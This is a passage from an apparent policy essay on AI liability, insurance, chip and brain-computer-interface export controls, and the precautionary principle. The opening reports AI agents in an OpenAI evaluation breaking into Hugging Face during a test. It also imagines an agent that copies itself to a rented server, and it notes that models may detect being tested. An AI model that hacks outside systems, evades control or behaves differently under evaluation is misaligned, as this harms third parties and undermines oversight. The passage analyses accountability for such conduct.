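This gap became a practical problem in July 2026, when about 700 of the roughly 10,000 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports these figures from testimony by METR's president. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) reports that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. By then Hugging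 Face had contacted the FBI. In late July, Porcaro described the known loss of data as fairly benign because it consisted of answers to a test.

The new directive would not have helped Hugging Face even if it had already applied, because the incident happened during a test, the victim was a company, and the data were professional. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI directly for details of the attack and for $100 million of computing resources to build cyber defences.

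American law does not generally require a product to have been on sale before someone can sue. In September an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California over unauthorised access to computers and unfair business practices. The group wants a court order to prevent similar incidents and is not seeking damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". A California law signed in 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), but claimants must still prove the rest of their case.

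California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had announced a bill that would make companies liable when their agents break into other people's systems. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that negligence, product liability and consumer protection laws might already apply, but he preferred new legislation to years of confusing cases. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Criminal law is a poor substitute because it often requires proof of a person's intent. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic also regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

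Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling the agents "rogue". They argue that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour, and neglect managers' decisions and the test conditions, risk making the company's defence for it. Their point matters most under a fault rule, where a court must identify something that people at the company should have done differently. The label would make little difference under strict liability.

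Plaintiffs also need someone to sue. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, notes that California could identify OpenAI as the agents' owner. Lopez, who runs the AI Rights Institute, also imagines an agent that copies itself to a rented server and pays the bills from its own cryptocurrency wallet. Nobody has documented such a system. The Linux Foundation launched a project in November to help people trace agents to their operators, but such a register is least useful for agents that avoid registering.

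### The chatbot death cases

The most advanced American litigation over AI harm to individuals concerns teenagers who killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. The company argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let the product liability claims proceed. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* calls the decision "a complete game-changer" because it treated the chatbot as a product rather than a service.

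The judge ruled only that the case could continue, and did not find the chatbot defective or responsible for the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will rule in this case on whether a chatbot is a product.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died that April allege that ChatGPT's design encouraged him to depend on it and that OpenAI released the model too quickly. OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had broken its terms of use. Even under strict liability, a court would have to decide whether the product was defective and what caused the death.

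Both companies changed their products before any court had found them liable. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character Technologies stopped open-ended conversations with under-18s that November. Publicity and pressure from politicians may explain some of these changes, but the timing fits the claim that liability deters in advance. The lawsuits also moved faster than the EU's work on AI standards. The families had a recognised injury, an identifiable product and records of the conversations, all of which would be missing from most cases of slow and widespread harm.

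### Punitive damages for uninsurable risk

The American law professor Gabriel Weil wants to extend liability to catastrophes. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he explains that advanced AI creates "externalities", risks to people outside any transaction with the developer. The notice for his talk at Harvard (2026) lists strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

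Punitive damages are payments on top of compensation. Weil would use them when a smaller accident revealed that the company had also risked a catastrophe. Suppose a company's conduct has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $50 million accident and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion, but the company would never be able to pay for it. If the smaller accident happened, a court could add:

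$1 billion ÷ 0.10 = $10 billion

The accident has a 10 per cent chance of happening, so the company would expect to pay an extra $1 billion, which equals the expected cost of the catastrophe. That would give it a reason to prevent a disaster for which nobody could ever sue it. The Hugging Face intrusion is the kind of case Weil has in mind, because it did modest damage but may be evidence of a larger danger.

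However, the court would need to know the 0.1 per cent figure. The groups in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave probabilities of extinction from AI that differed eightfold, and an eightfold increase in the probability would raise the award from $10 billion to $80 billion. The larger award might also bankrupt the company, in which case the extra damages would add no deterrence. In the example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, whereas the US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that awards of ten times the compensation or more would rarely be constitutional. Judges also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Legislators could change some of these rules, but not the constitutional limit.

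Weil's method also depends on a smaller accident happening first and becoming public. The prospect of a $10 billion award would give a company a strong motive to hide such an accident. Gradual disempowerment might never produce a suitable case.

Porcaro's proposal to treat advanced AI as "ultrahazardous" is a simpler route to strict liability. American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities that remain very dangerous even when people take care, such as blasting with explosives. They are less willing to apply it to common activities, and more than a billion people use AI. But only a few companies train the most capable models, so a court could reasonably distinguish training from everyday use.

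Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, thinks it premature to rely on lawsuits while norms for careful AI development are still forming. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replies that a proposed ban on state AI laws could remove emerging accountability without replacing it. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that liability could bring the dynamism of American software "to a dramatic halt", and notes that lawyers have struggled to define a standard of care for software developers. Strict liability avoids this second problem because it requires no such standard. Evidence from manufacturers suggests that moderate liability is compatible with investment in innovation, but the experience of implant suppliers shows that fear of unpredictable claims can hinder it.

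### Compulsory insurance

A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has less incentive to prevent it, and insurance can restore part of that incentive. Suppose the law requires the $10 billion company in the earlier example to carry $200 billion of cover. With a 1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion loss, a fair premium would be about $2 billion. If the insurer waived the premium once the company bought the $1 billion safeguard, the company would save about $1 billion. The insurer would have to inspect the safeguard. Otherwise, insurance could make the company less careful, because someone else would pay for the harm.

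It is doubtful that anyone would sell this cover. In 2025 the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital for all kinds of risk. AI losses could also arrive together, unlike most house fires, because a fault in a popular model could affect thousands of customers on the same day. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American policies, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. But Tran also describes large insurers trying out policies for financial losses from chatbot errors.

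Following the political scientist Louis Pauly, Tran sorts risks by their complexity and by how quickly people must respond. Private insurers do best when the victims and losses are easy to identify and the claims come soon. Nuclear accidents have longer-lasting effects, and insuring them usually requires some state support. Financial crises are complex but force governments to act quickly. Slow and complex harms, such as environmental damage, are the hardest to insure because companies and governments can always leave the cost to someone else. AI can cause all four kinds of harm, so compulsory insurance would cover its risks unevenly.

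### Compensation funds on the nuclear model

A fund can cover losses that one company could not, as in the American nuclear industry. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators had to buy private insurance of $50 million to $65 million, according to Tran, and the federal government guaranteed further compensation. Congress later replaced most of that guarantee with contributions from the industry. Each site now carries about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. After a serious accident, victims generally do not have to prove fault.

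Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants, and insurers came to use the institute's ratings in setting premiums. A similar fund for AI could give developers a reason to check one another's safeguards, though they would resist revealing trade secrets to competitors.

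The United States caps nuclear operators' liability for an accident at about $16 billion, which would cover 1.6 per cent of a $1 trillion loss. Congress would have to decide what to do about any loss above the cap. The cap amounts to a public subsidy and reduces the operators' incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

Unlimited liability does not ensure that a company can pay for widespread harm. Japan sets no limit on nuclear operators' liability, but the owner of the Fukushima plant had only 120 billion yen of compulsory cover for the site. Compensation has exceeded 10 trillion yen, and the company avoided collapse because the government arranged the money.

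Tran also considers the no-fault schemes that compensated people injured by Covid-19 vaccines in poorer countries without a long trial, even where courts were weak. Many scholars support no-fault compensation for AI, but few want governments to pay for all of it. Vaccination protects the public, whereas private companies develop most AI for profit. A state-funded scheme could leave taxpayers with the losses while shareholders kept the gains, and countries might compete for AI companies by offering weaker rules. Tran proposes no specific institution, partly because rivalry between states makes a binding agreement unlikely.

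A compensation fund is easier to design for neurotechnology. The revised EU directive lets member states set up schemes to compensate people injured by defective products whose makers have gone bankrupt, preferably without public money. Users of Second Sight's implants might not have qualified, because a device without technical support is not necessarily defective. A separate scheme could cover them. If one implant maker in ten failed and each abandoned patient needed $50,000 of care, a levy of $5,000 per implant would cover the average cost. This calculation is possible because there are few patients, doctors know who they are, and money can pay for the repairs or surgery they need.

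## Export controls on chips, software and brain-computer interfaces

Liability works only against someone a court can reach. A government cannot sue a foreign army over its use of AI, but it can try to stop the army from getting AI chips. The United States has used export controls this way for encryption software and AI chips, and has spent years considering them for brain-computer interfaces.

### How the controls work

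An American company that wants to sell an AI chip abroad starts with the Commerce Control List, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes controlled items by their technical characteristics. For AI chips the main one is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation

Nvidia's H200 chip can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 15,832. (It manages about half as many 16-bit operations in the same time, so the score comes out the same.)

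If the score is above the threshold, the company checks the destination. China belongs to a group of countries under a US arms embargo. The company also checks the customer against the Entity List, which names organisations that sellers may not supply without a licence, even if the product is otherwise unrestricted. BIS then judges each licence application under a published policy. A "presumption of denial" means it will normally refuse, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open.

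Export controls affect who obtains a capability, while other laws govern its use at home. SpaceX needs no export licence to run Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee, however its models affect American jobs or privacy. Refusing a licence also does not change how the Chinese police use the chips they already own.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

Before October 2022 the United States mostly restricted chip sales to named Chinese organisations. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that applied to all of China and also covered equipment for making advanced chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) summarises the rule, which required a licence for chips with both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s). Connection speed matters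 because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by lowering one of them. It sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which matched the A100 and H100 in processing speed for AI but had slower connections.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Connection (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
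|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | Free until the 2023 revision |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | Free until the 2023 revision |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped using connection speed as a condition and added limits on total processing performance (TPP) per square millimetre of chip. Without a limit on density, a company could have split one powerful chip into several small ones that each fell below the threshold. Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 was just under a limit of 2,400, and its density of 2.9 was under the 3.2 that would have required a licence at that TPP. The H20 is slow at training models, but its memory is faster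 than the H100's, which makes it good at running a trained model for users. BIS closed this gap in 2025 by restricting the H20. The *FY2025 BIS Annual Report* lists the restriction among the agency's achievements, although the government agreed that summer to license sales again.

According to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, the 2023 revision also required sellers, from that November, to have a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to another country, such as Singapore.

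In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for almost the whole world. Close allies would have had easy access to chips, and most other countries would have had quotas. The rule would also have controlled the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but not published weights, which nobody can take back. Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

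That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new requirements, which reopened the third-country routes the rule was meant to close. The administration did not formally repeal the rule, and companies were unsure which older requirements still applied. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) partly cleared up the confusion with guidance telling exporters to keep seeking licences for Chinese-owned buyers abroad.

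The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then loosened the controls by moving some exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The revision covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, such as the H200, whose TPP is almost seven times the H20's. The seller must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment. Exports of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to users in the United States. The buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

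Chinese companies did not have to import chips if they could rent them in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim of the November 2026 rule as preventing companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) in total. This threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H200 chips.

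BIS designed the rule with earlier workarounds in mind. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, and the rule still applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Sellers also need licences for five more countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, unless the buyer is American. A Chinese company could perhaps still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. These chips would be of little use for training one large model but would work well for answering users' questions.

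The same rule closed a gap in the controls on rented chips, but it also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. A gap therefore remains for the models that companies produce with those chips.

### What a chip threshold measures

Four years of revisions show that chipmakers can design products to stay under a fixed threshold. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H20, and each chip forced BIS to set new thresholds. Part of the problem is that BIS responded slowly, taking about a year for the A800 and longer for the H20.

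*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that computing power is a poor measure of military danger. Ukraine's army runs models with millions of parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on devices about a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Chinese researchers built a dataset for training software to recognise radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers. Limits on large data centres would not stop either project.

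Gupta and Reddie also think the government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, which made the thresholds easy to renegotiate. When the Commerce Department dropped the diffusion rule, it emphasised the burden on industry and diplomatic relations rather than the weapons the rule was meant to prevent. Gupta and Reddie propose regulating AI according to a system's intended use and tested capabilities, with benchmarks that evaluators keep up to date.

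Their examples are convincing for drones and targeting software. Broad abilities such as finding new flaws in computer networks have depended much more on large-scale training, so computing power is a less misleading guide to them. Computing power is also easier to check, since a laboratory can measure a chip's speed in an afternoon. Tests of a model's abilities quickly become outdated, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

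### Effects on Chinese AI

The best evidence that the controls have had an effect concerns the number of chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a site in Inner Mongolia for the research group Epoch AI. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much electricity the computers could use, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. The operating buildings probably hold about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s.

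Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. The 90 per cent confidence interval for Horinger's capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. A comparison of two sites cannot represent two countries, but the national figures also show China behind. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

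Both articles attribute much of Huawei's disadvantage to export controls, and the technical explanation is plausible. Huawei depends on older manufacturing processes and lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a gap of about a hundredfold in total computing power. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips abroad, which is another sign of scarcity.

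Defenders of the controls use such figures to argue against selling the H200. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. They would equal about 37 sites the size of Horinger. But because of the 50 per cent cap, BIS could approve three million only if American users had received at least six million, so the scenario assumes very loose controls. The Council also writes that even a hundredfold rise in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That implies a gap of more than 200-fold, which is hard to reconcile with Somala and Bye's estimate of 25-fold.

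Export controls have had less effect on the models themselves. Chinese companies trained strong models such as DeepSeek-R1 on chips that complied with the rules at the time. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models that year, while the United States would keep its advantage in total computing power. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may be up to nine months behind.

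Better algorithms help explain why a large shortage of chips has produced a lag of only months. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If two countries use the same algorithms and differ only in computing power, the one with less reaches each ability later:

delay in years = log(gap in computing power) ÷ log(yearly improvement in algorithms)

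For a 25-fold gap, the delay is about 2.9 years at the slow rate and a little over nine months at the fast one. The fast result matches Ahmed's figure, but this may be a coincidence, because Chinese companies do not rely only on Huawei. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) lists three other sources: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and the outputs of American models, which developers use to train their own. Training on these outputs, called distillation, does not require any restricted chip to cross a border.

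Smuggling is hard to measure because successful smugglers leave few records. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled into China in 2024. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips.

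The most prominent case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), investigators suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on the company to protect relations with China. If so, the problem was a lack of political will, which a better threshold would not have fixed.

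China's own chips are beginning to fill part of the gap. Some companies already run DeepSeek's models for users on Huawei's Ascend chips. Running a finished model is easier than training one, so this does not show that DeepSeek could do without Nvidia. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

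The November 2026 rule is too recent for anyone to have measured its effects. Parekh notes that the US government and American AI companies acted against smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation in the same month, so it will be hard to tell how much of any later slowdown in China is due to this rule.

### Buying time

The strongest case for export controls is that even a temporary delay is valuable. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and want three more months to test a dangerous model. They can take the time and still be six months ahead. If they were only two months ahead, the same tests would let a foreign rival overtake them. Delay also gives governments time to repair vulnerable software, train inspectors and negotiate.

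Export controls on chips slow only American companies' foreign rivals. If one American company spends three months on safety tests, another can use those months to catch up, and the controls don't limit how many chips it can buy. The lead over foreign rivals would improve safety only if a law or an agreement also made all American companies use it for safety work. The chip rules contain no such requirement, and the January 2026 revision gives its purpose as maintaining American "technological superiority".

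Some people used the four years after October 2022 to prepare. Companies published their first safety frameworks, several governments set up institutes to test models, and the EU passed the AI Act, although it then postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Most of this would probably have happened without chip controls, since public alarm after ChatGPT's release was a more obvious cause. American companies also used the time to build data centres such as Colossus 2, which let them train more powerful models sooner. The controls may therefore have delayed dangerous AI abilities in China but not elsewhere.

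Huawei has brought forward its plans for new chips, and critics argue that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from it. If they are right, the controls become less effective the longer they last. However, China was already trying to replace foreign chips before 2022, and Somala and Bye still think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. A delay of several years seems realistic for chip production, but the delay for AI models may be only months.

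### Weakened encryption

The United States had already tried fixed technical limits on encryption exports in the 1990s. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and a longer key is harder to guess. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications, so companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were short. Netscape used 128-bit keys in the domestic version of its web browser and 40-bit keys, which have only about a trillion possible values, in the international version. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in about eight days using idle time on about 120 computers.

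By the end of the 1990s the controls were doing little to keep strong encryption from foreigners. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999. Supporters of the encryption program PGP had printed its source code as a book, exported the book legally and scanned it abroad. American companies were losing sales, and online shops needed a safe way for customers everywhere to pay. Courts were also starting to treat source code as protected speech. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most retail encryption products, with keys of any length, after a single review.

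The short keys survived the rules that had made them necessary. Web servers and browsers agree on a type of encryption at the start of each connection, and many kept the old export option so that they could still communicate with old software. In 2015 researchers at the French institute INRIA, Microsoft and elsewhere disclosed an attack called FREAK, which works as follows:

1. A browser asks a website for an encryption key of normal strength.
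2. An attacker who controls the network between them, for example in a café, changes the message so that it asks for an export key.
3. The website still supports the old option and sends a 512-bit key, the longest that the export rules had allowed for this purpose.
4. Because of a programming error, the browser accepts the weak key even though it did not ask for one.
5. The attacker works out the secret half of the key and can then read or change what passes between the browser and the website.

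In 1999, breaking a 512-bit key took an international team several months. By 2015 it took about seven hours on rented computers and cost roughly $100. Many servers used the same weak key until someone restarted them, so an attacker could break it once and use it against many visitors. Scans found that more than a third of websites with trusted certificates still offered export keys, and the vulnerable browsers included Apple's Safari. A few months later researchers disclosed a similar attack, Logjam, on another kind of export key.

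The weak keys that FREAK exploited existed only because of the export rules, and 15 years after the government relaxed those rules, the keys endangered Americans as well as foreigners. The attack was also possible because programmers had made a mistake and website operators had neglected to switch off an obsolete option. Researchers reported no sign that criminals had used the attack. FREAK is a clear case of lock-in caused by one of the four instruments. An export control does not directly govern a product's design, but it can change the design if the maker wants to sell abroad.

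The reasons for relaxing the encryption rules apply only partly to chips. People can print encryption code in a book, but chips require a factory, and few companies can make advanced processors. Model weights are closer to encryption software because people can copy them easily.

FREAK is more relevant to proposals for changing the chips themselves. Some senators want the Commerce Department to track AI chips after export. If it did so through a feature built into every chip, a flaw in that feature could affect American hospitals and banks for as long as they used the chips. Keeping records of buyers and inspecting data centres would avoid this risk but would be easier for smugglers to evade.

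### The inquiry into brain-computer interfaces

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control emerging technologies that are essential to national security before other countries agree to do the same. In November 2018, BIS listed brain-computer interfaces as a candidate for these controls. Its *Request for Comments Concerning the Imposition of Export Controls*, published in October 2021, describes possible military uses of the interfaces, such as helping soldiers make decisions together.

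The inquiry put twelve questions to the public, including whether the United States was ahead, whether controls on software would do more damage than controls on hardware, whether hackers could manipulate a user through the device, and one about ethical issues. These questions are broader than the OECD argument would lead one to expect for an export control. But under the Act, officials must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, whether controls would hold back American research and whether they would limit the technology's spread abroad. Mental privacy is not among these factors, so an answer about it could inform officials without giving them a clear basis for a decision.

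Most respondents opposed controls. Blackrock Neurotech, an American implant maker, asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to exempt rehabilitation devices, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Could Harm Innovation, Use of Brain-Computer Tech, BIS Hears* (2022). Controls might also have required foreign researchers in American laboratories to get licences, because sharing controlled technology with them counts as an export. BIS's *Brain Computer Interface (BCI) Two-Day Hybrid Conference at the Department of Commerce* (2023) records that the agency received only 18 comments, most of which stressed that the technology helps paralysed patients. BIS therefore held a conference in February 2023 to learn more. Around that time, Blackrock's chief executive, Marcus Gerhardt, told the Los Angeles Times that losing access to certain production sites would destroy the young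 industry (*Brain-implant companies balk at moves to regulate their nascent tech*, 2023).

No specific control followed, and Neurotech Reports' *Government strategy is shaping the global brain computer interface race* notes that BIS has still not issued a final rule. BIS had some reason to wait. In 2021 officials knew little about which interfaces would matter militarily, which is the information problem in Collingridge's dilemma, and a broad rule could have kept medical devices from patients.

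In the meantime, the government has relied on controls aimed at particular users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) restricted sales to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and its research institutes. The official reason, quoted in Fox Business' *Commerce Dept blacklists 37 entities over ties to China, Iran military modernization*, included "purported brain-control weaponry".

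Plexon, a small Texan company, later supplied the academy with equipment that records signals from electrodes in animals' brains. MLex's *US BIS announces enforcement settlement with Plexon Inc* (2026) reports that it supplied eight systems between February 2022 and August 2023. Plexon agreed to a $1.7 million penalty, which BIS suspended on condition that the company audits its exports and commits no further violations for five years. Export Law Blog's *Company Fined $1.7M for Export of Animal Mind-Reading Machine* suggests that Plexon may not have realised who the buyer was, because it sold through a distributor.

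Export Law Blog also criticises BIS for citing its unfinished inquiry in the case. BIS had defined a brain-computer interface as a two-way link, while Plexon's equipment only records. By contrast, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$1.7 Million Penalty for Export Violations* (2026) describes the equipment as a brain-computer interface. The case did not depend on this definition because the academy was on the Entity List. A list of users can therefore control exports before anyone agrees on a technical threshold, but sellers have to find out who the real buyer is.

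The US Treasury now proposes to restrict money as well as goods. Its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), open for comment until 7 December, would bar Americans from certain investments in sensitive foreign technologies. Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026) reports that this would include most new private investments in Chinese companies that develop or produce brain-computer interfaces. The proposal sets no technical threshold for these devices and does not require them to have a military purpose, whereas it restricts investment in quantum sensors only if they are meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. It appears to cover EEG headsets as well as implants.

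A rule without a threshold prevents companies from designing products to fall just below it, but it treats a meditation headband like a military implant. It may also come too late to preserve an American lead. Bettelheim (2026), in *Brain implants fuel U.S.-China bioscience rivalry*, reports that in spring 2026 China approved an implant that helps people with spinal injuries move their hands, which may be the world's first commercial brain-computer interface of its kind. A commission created by Congress blames domestic regulatory bottlenecks and funding problems for slowing American companies, and wants a clearer route to approval and public payment for the devices.

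The proposed investment ban would not protect users' mental privacy either. It would stop an American fund from buying a stake in a Chinese start-up that makes headbands that record brain activity, but the fund could still invest in an American company that sells the same product and keeps its customers' recordings.

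## Precaution and learning from mistakes

American officials did not know which brain-computer interfaces would matter to foreign armies, so they imposed no general export control. Governments face a similar choice whenever they cannot foresee a technology's effects. They can take precautions by restricting the technology before anyone has proved it harmful, or they can let people use it and correct mistakes as they appear.

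### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration on the environment, which 178 countries signed in 1992. Under this version, "lack of full scientific certainty" about a threat of serious or irreversible damage is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The version is weak because it rules out one excuse for doing nothing but does not require any particular action. A government can accept it and still decide that a measure costs too much.

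Strong versions of the precautionary principle require action or make developers prove that their product is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of academics and campaigners drafted in January 1998, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Laws already put this burden on companies that want to sell pesticides or medicines.

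The European Commission took a middle position on precaution in 2000. According to Percival's *Risk, Uncertainty and Precaution*, the Commission's guidelines apply when officials have identified a potentially dangerous effect but scientists cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Under the guidelines, any restriction should be proportionate and consistent with earlier ones, and officials should consider its costs and benefits and review it as evidence improves.

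The Commission's version applies only when someone has already identified the danger, so it covers what Stirling calls uncertainty but not ignorance. It would have given officials in 1930 no reason to restrict chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the new refrigerants that later damaged the ozone layer, because nobody then suspected that they were harmful.

### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. He and Robert Hahn wrote in 2005 that the principle, taken seriously, "can be paralyzing, providing no direction at all".

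In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and other cured meat, can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal kind of food poisoning. A strong precautionary rule would forbid both using nitrites, because they might cause cancer, and removing them, because people might get botulism. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* describes how American regulators instead reduced the permitted amount and required producers to add vitamin C or a similar substance, which blocks the harmful reaction. Brain implants pose the same problem, since an implant may cause an infection, but refusing it may leave a paralysed person unable to communicate.

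Sunstein thinks people avoid this paralysis only by ignoring some of the risks. Percival summarises a study of 100 risks, led by Jonathan Wiener, that is consistent with this view. It found that Europe and the United States were roughly equally precautionary overall, but about different risks. For example, Europe was stricter on genetically modified food and the United States on diesel exhaust.

Percival answers that Sunstein is attacking a straw man, because governments have adopted the weak version, which does not dictate how strict a rule should be. That is a fair description of the Rio Declaration, but it also makes the weak version little help to an official deciding how strict to be.

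A better reply is to apply the strong version only to catastrophic or irreversible harm. Sunstein himself accepts some form of the principle for catastrophic risks that are too uncertain for cost-benefit analysis. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, proposed conditions for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision-makers should do so if they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about the gains they would give up, and the other options could lead to an unacceptable disaster. The disaster must also be a realistic possibility.

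Gardiner's condition about probabilities clearly holds for human extinction caused by AI. The condition about gains is disputed, because people who expect AI to cure diseases believe restricting it would sacrifice a great deal. Restricting AI might also carry a catastrophic risk, if AI could have helped to stop a pandemic. Gardiner's conditions therefore support precautions that sacrifice little, such as tracking large clusters of chips, more clearly than they support a halt to AI development. The same is true of Weitzman's argument about extreme outcomes.

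### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case against precaution in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people learn what is dangerous mainly by trying things. If they must prove that something is safe before they may try it, they never get the knowledge that would make them safer.

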